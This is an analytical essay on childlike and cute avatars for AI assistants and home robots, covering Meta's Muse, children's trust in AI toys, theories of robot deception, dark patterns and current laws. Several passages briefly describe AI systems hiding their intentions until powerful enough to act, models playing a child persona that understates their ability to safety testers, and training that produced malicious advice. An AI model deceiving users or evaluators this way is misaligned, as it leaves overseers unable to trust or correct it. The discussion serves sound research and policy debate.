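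Home robots raise similar concerns. In June 2026, Ryan Calo, who co-directs the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, warned in The Washington Post that a new generation of them would be "dangerously cute". Tech Policy Lab's *Human vulnerability to 'cuteness' could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026) summarises the dangers as internet connectivity, outside control and the influence of AI. Calo's main objection is that "someone else designed and controls" any technology in the home, which also applies to devices that aren't cute, such as thermostats. Cuteness matters because people bond with adorable things and may let in a robot they would otherwise have kept out. A home robot can also move around and carry a camera with it, so wrongly accepting one could do more harm than making the same mistake with an app.

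### Whether Muse attracts children

Muse is for adults only. Meta asks users for their date of birth and looks at any linked Facebook or Instagram accounts. If it finds no clear sign that someone is an adult, it asks for a credit card, as Infobae's *Creadoras de OnlyFans acusan a Meta de permitirle a su IA Muse* (2026) explains. The age limit matters because Muse will hold sexually explicit text conversations with adults.

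Critics make several claims that need different evidence. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, says that some of Jolly's features, especially its round shape, appeal to young children. In TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?*, the AI safety specialist Kavya Pearlman calls the design a deliberate attempt to attract young people. Campaigners in the same article also argue that age checks won't stop teenagers who are desperate to use a popular gadget.

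Meta's spokesperson Daniel Roberts dismissed the complaint as "a story in search of a story" and said people customise avatars because it is fun and brings them joy.

Golin's claim is plausible, since young children in the eye-tracking experiment preferred babyish faces even on animals. But many adults collect Labubus, the furry dolls that reporters often compare with Jolly, so a company that wanted only adult customers might still choose this design. Some of the experts WIRED interviewed thought that Meta wasn't necessarily aiming at children, and pointed to Japan's long history of selling technology with cute characters. Neither side has produced the internal documents needed to establish Meta's intentions, or a count of how many minors get past the age checks.

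The White Hatter, a Canadian online safety group, is more concerned about what happens once a child has a Muse Charm. A 1990s Tamagotchi responded to a few buttons, but the group expects the Charm to talk, remember its owner's history and imitate empathy. Most of this depends on the software rather than the face. Pearlman also warns that growing up with such devices permanently shapes a child's brain, but the devices are too new for anyone to have followed children who grew up with one.

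### Children's trust in AI toys

Toys made for children raise the question of trust more directly. In May 2026, Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker, in *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, warned that young children often treat objects as if they were alive, and that this can lead them to trust AI too much. They cite a study of children aged six to ten, many of whom believed that AI assistants:

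- can be a friend (65%)
- would be good to spend time with when lonely (48%)
- can think (46%)
- can be trusted with a secret (41%)

The 2021 study shows that many children will trust a machine without a face, but it was about a familiar voice assistant, so it doesn't show what a face adds. The children were also more discriminating than the main worry suggests, since far more of them thought an assistant could be a friend than thought it could keep a secret. Putting the same software in a toy bear might lead more children to think it could keep a secret, or might only lead more of them to think it could be a friend. To find out, researchers would have to give children the same voice in a bear and in a plain speaker, and see which one they told their secrets to.

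MIT psychologist Sherry Turkle objects mainly to what AI toys say. She argues in TechRadar's *'This use of the first person in chatbots has got to go'* that anyone who wants a toy to tell a child "I love you" needs a very strong case for it. She was speaking on a panel with Mike Rizkalla, who makes Snorble, a smart companion that works without a screen or an internet connection. Rizkalla is optimistic about AI but agreed that the incentives of investors and builders don't match what is good for families. He said that a poorly designed AI toy is only a chatbot in a fluffy covering.

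Turkle thinks an ordinary teddy bear is harmless because the child makes up everything it says, but a bear that says it loves the child is different, however plain its face. If she is right, a rule about what toys may say would protect children better than a rule about how cute they may look. Another panellist, Mimi Ito of the University of California, Irvine, was sceptical of age-based rules and thought parents should mostly decide.

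### What downloads can't show

Muse had an estimated 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*, and over 5 million by 30 September, according to Clubic's *Meta autorise son IA à envoyer des sextos*. TechRadar later reported more than 1.8 million daily users in the United States and Canada. Meta promoted the mascot, Jolly, at Connect about two weeks after the launch, but these figures don't show whether Jolly contributed to Muse's popularity.

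Some reports say that Muse reached the top of the App Store only after Connect. But on 24 September, Dellinger (2026), in *Don't Believe His Lies*, wrote that it had been near the top ever since its launch. The download figures give a rough idea of what changed:

first 14 days: 2.8 million / 14 ≈ 200,000 a day

next 8 days: (5.0 − 2.8) million / 8 ≈ 275,000 a day.

Downloads may have sped up by over a third, although the two totals come from different reports and may not count the same thing. Even if the increase is real, it could be due to Zuckerberg's keynote at Connect, the new features announced there or the heavy press coverage. Muse was also free, well reviewed and usable inside WhatsApp. People could make avatars from the first day, so there is no period without them for comparison.

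Comparing Muse with Dots doesn't show how such a character affects popularity either. Both have fuzzy characters, but one product was free and the other began on paid plans, so a difference in popularity would have more to do with price than with the characters' appearance.

Meta could compare users who have made an avatar with users who haven't, but this would be misleading too, because keen users are more likely to make one. Take some invented numbers. Suppose half of all users are enthusiasts, of whom 80% make an avatar and 70% connect their email. Among the rest, 20% make an avatar and 30% connect their email. The avatar itself has no effect on anyone. The share who connect their email would then be

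with an avatar: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

without one: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38%.

The 24-point gap comes entirely from who chose to make an avatar.

A company can avoid this problem by randomly assigning each new user either the mascot or a plain icon, with the same model and instructions behind both. It could then count how many people choose "allow always" and how many later withdraw access. If 40% chose "allow always" with the icon and 42% with the mascot, a test with about 9,500 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of 19,000 people is about 1% of Muse's daily users in North America.

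Meta's launch announcement doesn't mention such a test, and neither the company's spokespeople nor its critics seem to have cited one. The test would be even more useful with a third group that saw a friendly adult face, because otherwise nobody could tell whether people were responding to the character's childlike appearance or just to the presence of a character.

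## When an appearance misleads people about an AI's intentions

A company can give an AI agent a furry face and also publish an accurate list of everything the agent can do. The list is true and a drawing isn't a statement, so whether the company has deceived anybody depends on what counts as deception.

### Three kinds of robot deception

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, says that a robot deceives people when it sends a signal that breaks the expectations people normally have of such signals, and this serves some ulterior purpose. The signal can be a statement, a movement or the robot's appearance, and the purpose can belong to the robot or to somebody behind it. Danaher sorts cases by what the signal is about:

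- External state deception misleads people about the outside world.
- Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has a capacity or inner state that it lacks.
- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or inner state that it has.

If an assistant tells a user that a mole is harmless when it has evidence of the opposite, that is external state deception whatever the assistant looks like. A childlike avatar could only change how believable the lie is, and research on faces supports an effect in either direction, since people expect a babyfaced adult to be honest but a child to make things up.

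An avatar that sniffles when the user closes the app suggests a loneliness that the system probably doesn't feel. Critics such as Turkle object to sociable machines because of this kind of pretence. Danaher thinks it is mostly not deception. Nobody can look inside a partner's mind to check that the love is real, so people judge by behaviour, and he sees no good reason to use a stricter test for robots. On his view, which he calls ethical behaviourism, people are entitled to treat a robot's care as genuine if it consistently acts as if it cares. The view is about what evidence people should go by, and it leaves open what is happening inside the machine.

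The evidence has to be complete and consistent, though. Danaher says that eyes painted on a robot shouldn't convince anyone that it can see, and that a user in doubt should check whether it can describe her clothes. A childlike face is similarly weak evidence. If an AI with a cartoon four-year-old as its avatar drafts a lease and negotiates the rent, its behaviour contradicts its face, and the face is misleading by Danaher's test.

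Danaher considers hidden state deception the most serious kind, and draws on the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin and thick relations to explain why. Thin relations, such as buying a coffee, come with few duties, while thick relations, such as friendship, rest on a shared history and involve a duty of loyalty. If a companion robot uses the signs of friendship to create a thick relation and then secretly records its owner for an advertiser, Danaher calls this betrayal and not just a breach of data rules. He argues that the robot owes its loyalty to the user and not to the manufacturer, who is outside the friendship.

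If childlike looks make people feel responsible for a machine, the relationship could feel thick sooner, and Danaher's duty of loyalty would then apply sooner. Regulators could enforce this duty without having to decide which faces are too cute. Danaher notes that the law already imposes such duties on lawyers and trustees, though it would have to extend them to cover most uses of robots.

Ordinary people seem to share his ranking, at least in part. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) describes a study by Andres Rosero in which 498 people read about a robot in medical, cleaning or retail work. They disapproved most of a cleaning robot that secretly filmed, less of a shop robot that pretended to be in pain, and least of a care robot that lied to spare a patient distress. But the study used only one story for each kind of deception, and most people would object to secret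 filming and forgive a kind lie whether a robot or a person was responsible. The study may have measured attitudes to those acts more than to the three kinds of deception.

### When nobody means to deceive

Danaher's definition requires an ulterior purpose, so it excludes what may be the most common case, in which users are misled but no one intended to mislead them. For example, a company gives its agent a friendly face because customers like it, and no one knows that the agent sometimes cheats. Users then wrongly think the agent is harmless.

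Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, would still call this deception, because they define deception by the false belief of the person deceived rather than the deceiver's aims. They think it is wrong when it harms individuals or society. Their definition suits AI avatars better than one based on intent, since developers often don't know what a model will do. But it is very broad and, on its own, can't distinguish a careless company from an unlucky one.

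Danaher allows for a robot that hides its intentions for its own ends. Some AI safety researchers worry about a system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. A plush face would help such a system hide its intentions, and the company that chose the face would be unknowingly assisting in the deception.

### Eyes that look away

Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues (2017), in *Averting Robot Eyes*, look for ways home robots could protect people's privacy. Danaher recounts their example of a robot that turns its eyes away from a user while a hidden camera keeps recording. They want "honest anthropomorphism", in which human-like features don't give a false idea of what the machine is doing. Leong and Selinger (2019), in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, classify the ways a design can break this principle, which they call dishonest anthropomorphism. According to Danaher, they worry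 that human features trigger expectations automatically, so a person feels unobserved when the robot's eyes turn away, even if it can see in infrared.

An AI agent's plush character would mislead a user if it went to sleep when she closed the app, even though the agent was still reading her email. Muse, for example, keeps working after its user closes the app. A company could easily avoid the problem by keeping the character awake while the agent has work to do.

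The principle is harder to apply to a character's general look. Closed eyes suggest something fairly specific, that nobody is watching, which is either true or false, whereas round cheeks suggest harmlessness so vaguely that a company could deny having suggested anything.

Danaher also reports an objection from Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, who argue that people respond emotionally to such cues at once, without first forming a belief about what the robot is thinking. Without a false belief, people are not deceived. This may well be right, but the cue can still do harm. A user who clicks "allow always" because a round face put her at ease has made a worse decision, even if she never held any opinion about the face.

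### Cuteness as a dark pattern

Designers use "dark pattern" for a design that steers users against their own interests, such as a subscription that takes one click to start but a phone call to cancel. A design can be a dark pattern without creating a false belief, so the term avoids Damiano and Dumouchel's objection.

In their 2019 paper *Cuteness as a 'Dark Pattern' in Home Robots*, Cherie Lacey and Catherine Caudwell argue that cuteness favours short-term pleasure over long-term decisions, takes away some of the user's conscious control, and produces feelings in order to collect data about those feelings. In a 2017 article for The Conversation, they had pointed out that robots such as Jibo and Kuri seemed deliberately weakened. Some had no limbs and others couldn't speak or move, although engineers could have built a robot with limbs that did both. This makes the owner feel stronger than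 the robot, even though the robot has cameras and an internet connection. Lacey and Caudwell also cite the media scholar Luke Stark, who argues that the more warmly people feel towards a device, the less they guard their privacy around it.

Roboticists give a more innocent explanation for the weakness. In Every Goddamn Day's *Cute robots get used to them* (2016), the Yale roboticist Brian Scassellati says that cuteness keeps expectations low, since nobody expects a cute puppy to put books back on a shelf. Low expectations were accurate in 2016, when home robots could do very little, and a cute body signalled this to buyers. Scassellati expected cuteness to matter less once robots became more capable.

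AI agents, by contrast, became capable before they were made cute. A cute look once gave users a fair idea of a machine's limits, but now it misleads them about those limits. This seems a better criticism of Muse and Dots than the charge of collecting emotional data, because it doesn't depend on what the companies intended.

The dark pattern argument has weak points. Lacey and Caudwell call their paper exploratory, and they didn't test whether owners of cute robots share more than owners of plain ones. Their main examples failed commercially, so cuteness can't be very hard to resist. *When it's Cute but also Dark* (Stockman, O'Connell and Nottingham, 2024) extends the idea to screens by analysing the game FarmVille 3. It finds cuteness throughout the game and a company with a clear financial interest in its users' data, but it doesn't establish that the cuteness affects players.

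The next home robots may provide a better test. Calo's *House Robots Are Coming* describes the Familiar, a furry, dog-sized robot from one of the Roomba's creators. It walks from room to room and logs information about its owners.

### Four levels of anthropomorphic deception

Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, grade systems by what they claim about themselves. Each level adds a claim to the one before, starting with humanlikeness, then agency (acting independently towards a goal), and then selfhood (having feelings and a lasting identity).

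| Level | What the system claims | Example | When it may be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing human | A silent robot vacuum cleaner | Cleaning, deliveries |
| 1 | Humanlikeness, with reminders that it is a machine | "I am just a robot" | Most uses |
| 2 | Humanlikeness and agency | A fitness coach that says "I believe in you!" | Where there is a strong reason, such as learning |
| 3 | Selfhood as well | A companion that says it misses the user | Rare emergencies, such as preventing a suicide |

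A few words can move a machine from one level to another. Babel and colleagues imagine a vacuum cleaner that jumps directly to level 3 by saying it loves to vacuum, then returns to level 1 by admitting that it was joking and can't love anything. They want users to consent at every level, through a conversation about the system's aims and methods rather than a page of small print.

The framework measures claims to be human, so it doesn't capture much about childlikeness. A plush creature that keeps reminding people it is only a program stays at level 1, however harmless it looks. The reminder could even make it seem more harmless than it is. "I'm just a little program" is a sensible correction from a system that looks up recipes, but it badly understates an agent that can send email and spend money. Babel and colleagues treat agency as something machines can't really have, whereas people who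 use an agent need to know that it pursues goals.

In one of their level 2 examples, a reading tool tells a child, "I learn so much when you read to me!" The tool is playing a younger pupil, which may help the child practise. Babel and colleagues call the resulting difficulty "Santa Claus AI", because an adult must eventually decide when and how to tell the child the truth.

### Users who play along

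The best reply to all these critics is that users aren't fooled. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares talking machines to stage magic. A magician's audience knows it is watching an illusion and has paid to see it. Users of a cute assistant may likewise enjoy the performance without believing in it, and protecting them from a pleasure they chose would be condescending.

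This is probably true of most people who dress their avatar in a toga. But an audience agrees to be fooled only about certain things. People at a magic show agree to be fooled about where the coin went, but they would still object if the magician took their wallets while they were distracted. Similarly, a user who plays along with the idea that an assistant is a small furry creature hasn't agreed to be misled about which messages it reads.

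Playing along also doesn't seem to stop the picture from affecting people's judgement. The students who saw the cute avatar in Zhang and Liu's experiment knew that it represented an AI, but still gave a lower estimate of the chance that it would divert the trolley. They may have been playing along too, but if so, pretending still changed their prediction of what a machine would do.

### Helping people use a useful tool

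Friendly design also has practical benefits. Kaminski and colleagues accept that home robots can be useful if people trust them enough to use them. According to Robohub's *We Robot conference 4 social robot demo*, a speaker named Danforth argued that household robots should start small and cute because people tolerate mistakes from pets and small children. Without that tolerance, buyers would expect perfection and give up on the robot after its first error.

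Human-likeness may also help people use AI well. In *On the necessity of a sin* (One Useful Thing), Ethan Mollick recommends treating AI as if it were a person, because it behaves like one in many ways. He was writing about GPT-4, which was good at human tasks such as writing and bad at machine tasks such as repeating a process exactly, so someone who thought of it as a calculator would have trusted it with the wrong jobs.

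Mollick's argument works because comparing AI to a person led to better predictions. A childlike avatar would also have to improve people's predictions. Someone who thinks of an agent as a four-year-old would usefully check its work, but would also assume that it couldn't have done anything serious while they were out. Danforth's tolerance has a similar drawback, because people may also forgive errors that should warn them.

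### Whether human-like AI puts people on guard

One defence of human-like design comes from people who think AI is dangerous. In the 2025 forum post *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, Seth Herd points out that people have most of the traits that worry AI safety researchers. They understand their situation, pursue goals, deceive one another and are sometimes dangerous. Someone who thinks of AI as a kind of person might therefore see the danger sooner than someone who thinks of it as software. Herd also expects early human-like agents to pursue their goals in strange ways, which would alarm the public before such systems become powerful enough to do great harm.

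Herd holds this view only weakly, and says it must come with a warning that AI lacks the social instincts that restrain most humans. One commenter objected that people already fall in love with chatbots and that love is blind. Another thought that a threatening chatbot would provoke a far stronger reaction if it were a robot in somebody's house. Herd replied that both reactions would occur, in different people, and that the overall result was hard to predict.

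Others reach a similar conclusion without sharing Herd's concern about public opinion. Marginal Revolution's *Anthropomorphizing AI?* (2026) quotes a writer known as Roon, who says that picturing "guys living in computers" will prepare people for the future better than the alternative. The economist Tyler Cowen largely agrees, although he thinks the chance that AI is sentient is vanishingly small.

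These arguments all depend on which kind of human an avatar brings to mind. An adult face might remind users that adults can scheme, but a childlike face brings to mind children, whom hardly anyone fears. So if Herd is right, that is a reason to give a powerful agent the face of a shrewd adult rather than a toddler. Nobody seems to have tested whether an adult face does make users more careful.

### What a child's face suggests about training

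A childlike appearance suggests that an AI system is weak, that it means well, and that kindness will make it better, which people tend to believe about children. None of this follows from how companies build AI systems. They train a model on a vast amount of text, adjust it by rewarding some responses over others, and add the avatar afterwards.

The idea that a childish system is weak is the easiest to test, because a language model can play a child. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities to fit the persona they simulate* (2024), Milička, Marklová and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, play 1,296 children aged one to six. They gave each simulated child a false-belief task, such as predicting where somebody will look for a toy that was moved while they were out of the room. Small children tend to give the toy's real location, because they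 don't yet take into account that the other person doesn't know it was moved.

The models' answers became more accurate and their language more complex as the age in the instructions went up, even though the models themselves stayed the same. GPT-4 sometimes did too well for its supposed age, but today's models would probably imitate children more accurately. A parent who hears a toy get a simple question wrong therefore learns very little about what the model behind it can do. The same is true for a safety tester who examines a model only in its childish persona.

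People who believe a childlike AI system means well are mistaken about children as well as about AI. Toddlers bite, grab and hit, and people call them harmless mainly because they are small enough for adults to pick up. An AI agent with a toddler's self-control and an adult's access to a bank account could do harm.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky long ago argued against the belief that nurture will improve an AI. He retells a story from an old science-fiction show that somebody had described to him. A spaceship captain finds the lever that makes an alien ship pass through asteroids, pulls it off and installs it on his own ship, which can then do the same. In reality the lever would do nothing by itself, because it only controls the machinery that lets the ship pass through asteroids. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the detached lever fallacy, and thinks people make it when they propose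 to make an AI kind by raising it in a loving family.

Kindness works on human children because evolution gave them brains that respond to it. A lizard raised with the same devotion would still behave like a lizard. Building an AI that responds to kindness by becoming kind is harder than building one that is always kind. Similarly, an animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs everything a permanently furry animal needs, plus a way to sense the cold. If programmers don't know how to make an AI kind, they also don't know how to make one that becomes kind when people love it.

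Yudkowsky wrote this in 2008, when many researchers still expected to write an AI's knowledge by hand. Language models weaken the argument somewhat, because they learn from human writing and can pick up human responses from it, including gratitude. Kindness can therefore influence how a model behaves, but only through a learned imitation of how people respond to kindness. Nobody knows how reliable that imitation is when the system has something to gain by acting differently.

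Some writers defend the comparison with parenting. The psychologist Alison Gopnik suggests that people who want AI to share human goals should study caregivers, who face a similar problem with every child. De Kai's book *Raising AI* argues more broadly that we should bring AI up rather than defend against it. *Raising AI by lowering expectations*, a review of the book, agrees with that framing but disagrees with De Kai about who the parents are.

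A childlike avatar encourages users to feel responsible for the AI's character, as a parent would, but if anybody has that role, it is the company that trains the model. Training does shape a model's character. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Evans and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then gave malicious advice in conversations unrelated to code. But a user who speaks gently to a plush assistant doesn't normally change the model. At most, her kindness goes into the assistant's notes about her, or into data that the company may use later.

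### A superintelligent baby

The forum post *Would you kill a superintelligent baby?* asks readers whether they would kill a hypothetical human baby at birth if it had an IQ in the thousands and was innocent and helpless now but might one day dominate humanity. The baby represents an early AI system, and killing it represents shutting down the project before the system becomes too capable to control.

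Most of the replies were hostile. One reader wouldn't answer because the scenario leaves out too much, such as how anyone knows the baby's intelligence and what else they know about its character. They also noted that most people judge killing an existing being very differently from preventing one from existing. Another reader complained about assumptions made without argument.

The comparison between an AI system and a baby fails in other ways too. A company can switch off an AI system, keep a copy and start it again next year. A baby grows up naturally, while an AI system usually becomes more capable because somebody decides to train it further. Everyone also agrees that babies can suffer, but there is no such agreement about AI systems.

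The post is more useful as an example of the problem than as a guide to shutdown decisions. If the question had been about switching off an untested computer program, few readers would have hesitated. Nearly all of the reluctance comes from the word "baby", which gives readers no information about the system. An avatar with a baby's face could have the same effect on an engineer about to switch off a system, though the experiments with pleading robots did not compare a childlike machine with an adult one.

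### Looks that fit an AI's moral status

In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2025), Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo propose that designers make AI systems that prompt emotional reactions appropriate to the systems' real capacities and moral status (how much their interests matter for their own sake). A design can prompt too strong a reaction, as when an owner gives up sleep to comfort a toy with no feelings, or too weak a one, as when a system that can suffer looks like a spreadsheet. It can also prompt the wrong kind of emotion.

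The main difficulty is that experts disagree about what, if anything, AI systems feel. Anyone who shares Cowen's view of AI sentience would consider a suffering face an overshoot. Danaher would take a robot's distress seriously if all its behaviour supported it, and might want the robot to have a face that could show distress. Schwitzgebel and Sebo recognise this disagreement, and also ask how far designers may shape users' feelings without disrespecting their freedom to choose.

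Even a design that followed the policy perfectly could mislead people about danger, because something can have moral status and still be harmful. A tiger cub and a kitten can both suffer, and an owner should care about both, but only the tiger will be able to kill her in two years. If an AI system did turn out to have feelings, a soft, vulnerable face would reflect its moral status fairly but could still make users think it was harmless. They would need separate information about what it can do and how well it has behaved in tests.

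### What the law covers

Current laws mostly deal with machines that people mistake for human beings. The table gives the date on which each began to apply.

| Law | Applies from | Main rule | Whether it covers a falsely harmless look |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | Bans harmful manipulation | Only if significant harm is likely |
| New York's law on AI companions | 5 November 2025 | Users must hear that they aren't talking to a human | No |
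| California's Senate Bill 243 | 1 January 2026 | The same, if users could be misled | Barely |
| China's interim measures | 15 July 2026 | Regulates emotional interaction | Perhaps, for emotional services |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Users must know that they are dealing with an AI | No |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not require a notice when it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person that they are dealing with an AI. A realistic face like Emma's would normally need a notice, but a talking egg with pink cheeks might not, since nobody would mistake it for a person. Makers therefore have less to disclose when an avatar looks less human, even if it looks completely innocent.

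Article 5 addresses the problem more directly. It bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", or techniques that people can't consciously notice. The ban applies if these techniques seriously impair somebody's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and if that decision causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age or disability, which could protect children and people with dementia. Babel and colleagues think systems at their level 3 may already be illegal under these rules.

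A cute face alone would rarely meet all of these conditions. A regulator would have to show that the face, rather than the wording of a button or the user's haste, led to the decision. The effects in most of the experiments are so small that this would be very hard to prove in an individual case.

An older EU law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, may fit better. It treats a product's marketing as misleading if the overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer about the product's risks, even when every stated fact is correct. An avatar that makes an AI system look more harmless than it is fits that description quite well. The deception must also be likely to affect what the consumer decides to buy or do with the product. No ruling seems to have applied the directive to a mascot.

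China's measures cover a different range of products. Article 2, in the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, applies them to services that imitate a natural person's personality, thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. When regulators published a draft in December 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) said much would depend on whether the rules covered only AI companions or nearly all chatbots. The final wording suggests that they cover a furry companion, even though it doesn't look human, but probably not a furry assistant that only books trains.

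China's measures also address influence more than European disclosure rules do. The law firm Han Kun describes them as the first to make "anthropomorphic inducement" the central risk, and the draft forbade providers from using emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions. A company that used a childlike character to get a lonely user's bank details might break such a rule even if the user knew the character was an AI. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that providers are liable if they don't comply. According to Han Kun, the internet regulator has also consulted on separate rules for "digital virtual humans", which would deal more directly with the figures people see on screen.

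New York requires operators of AI companions to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California requires operators to say that a chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it is human, or if they know that the user is a minor. For minors, they must also, by default, repeat the notice and suggest a break every three hours. Both states also require operators to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide.

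California's law requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. The warning is mild, but it is the only required notice in these two state laws that a friendly character might be bad for users. Users who can already see that a character isn't human need this kind of information more than another reminder that it is an AI.
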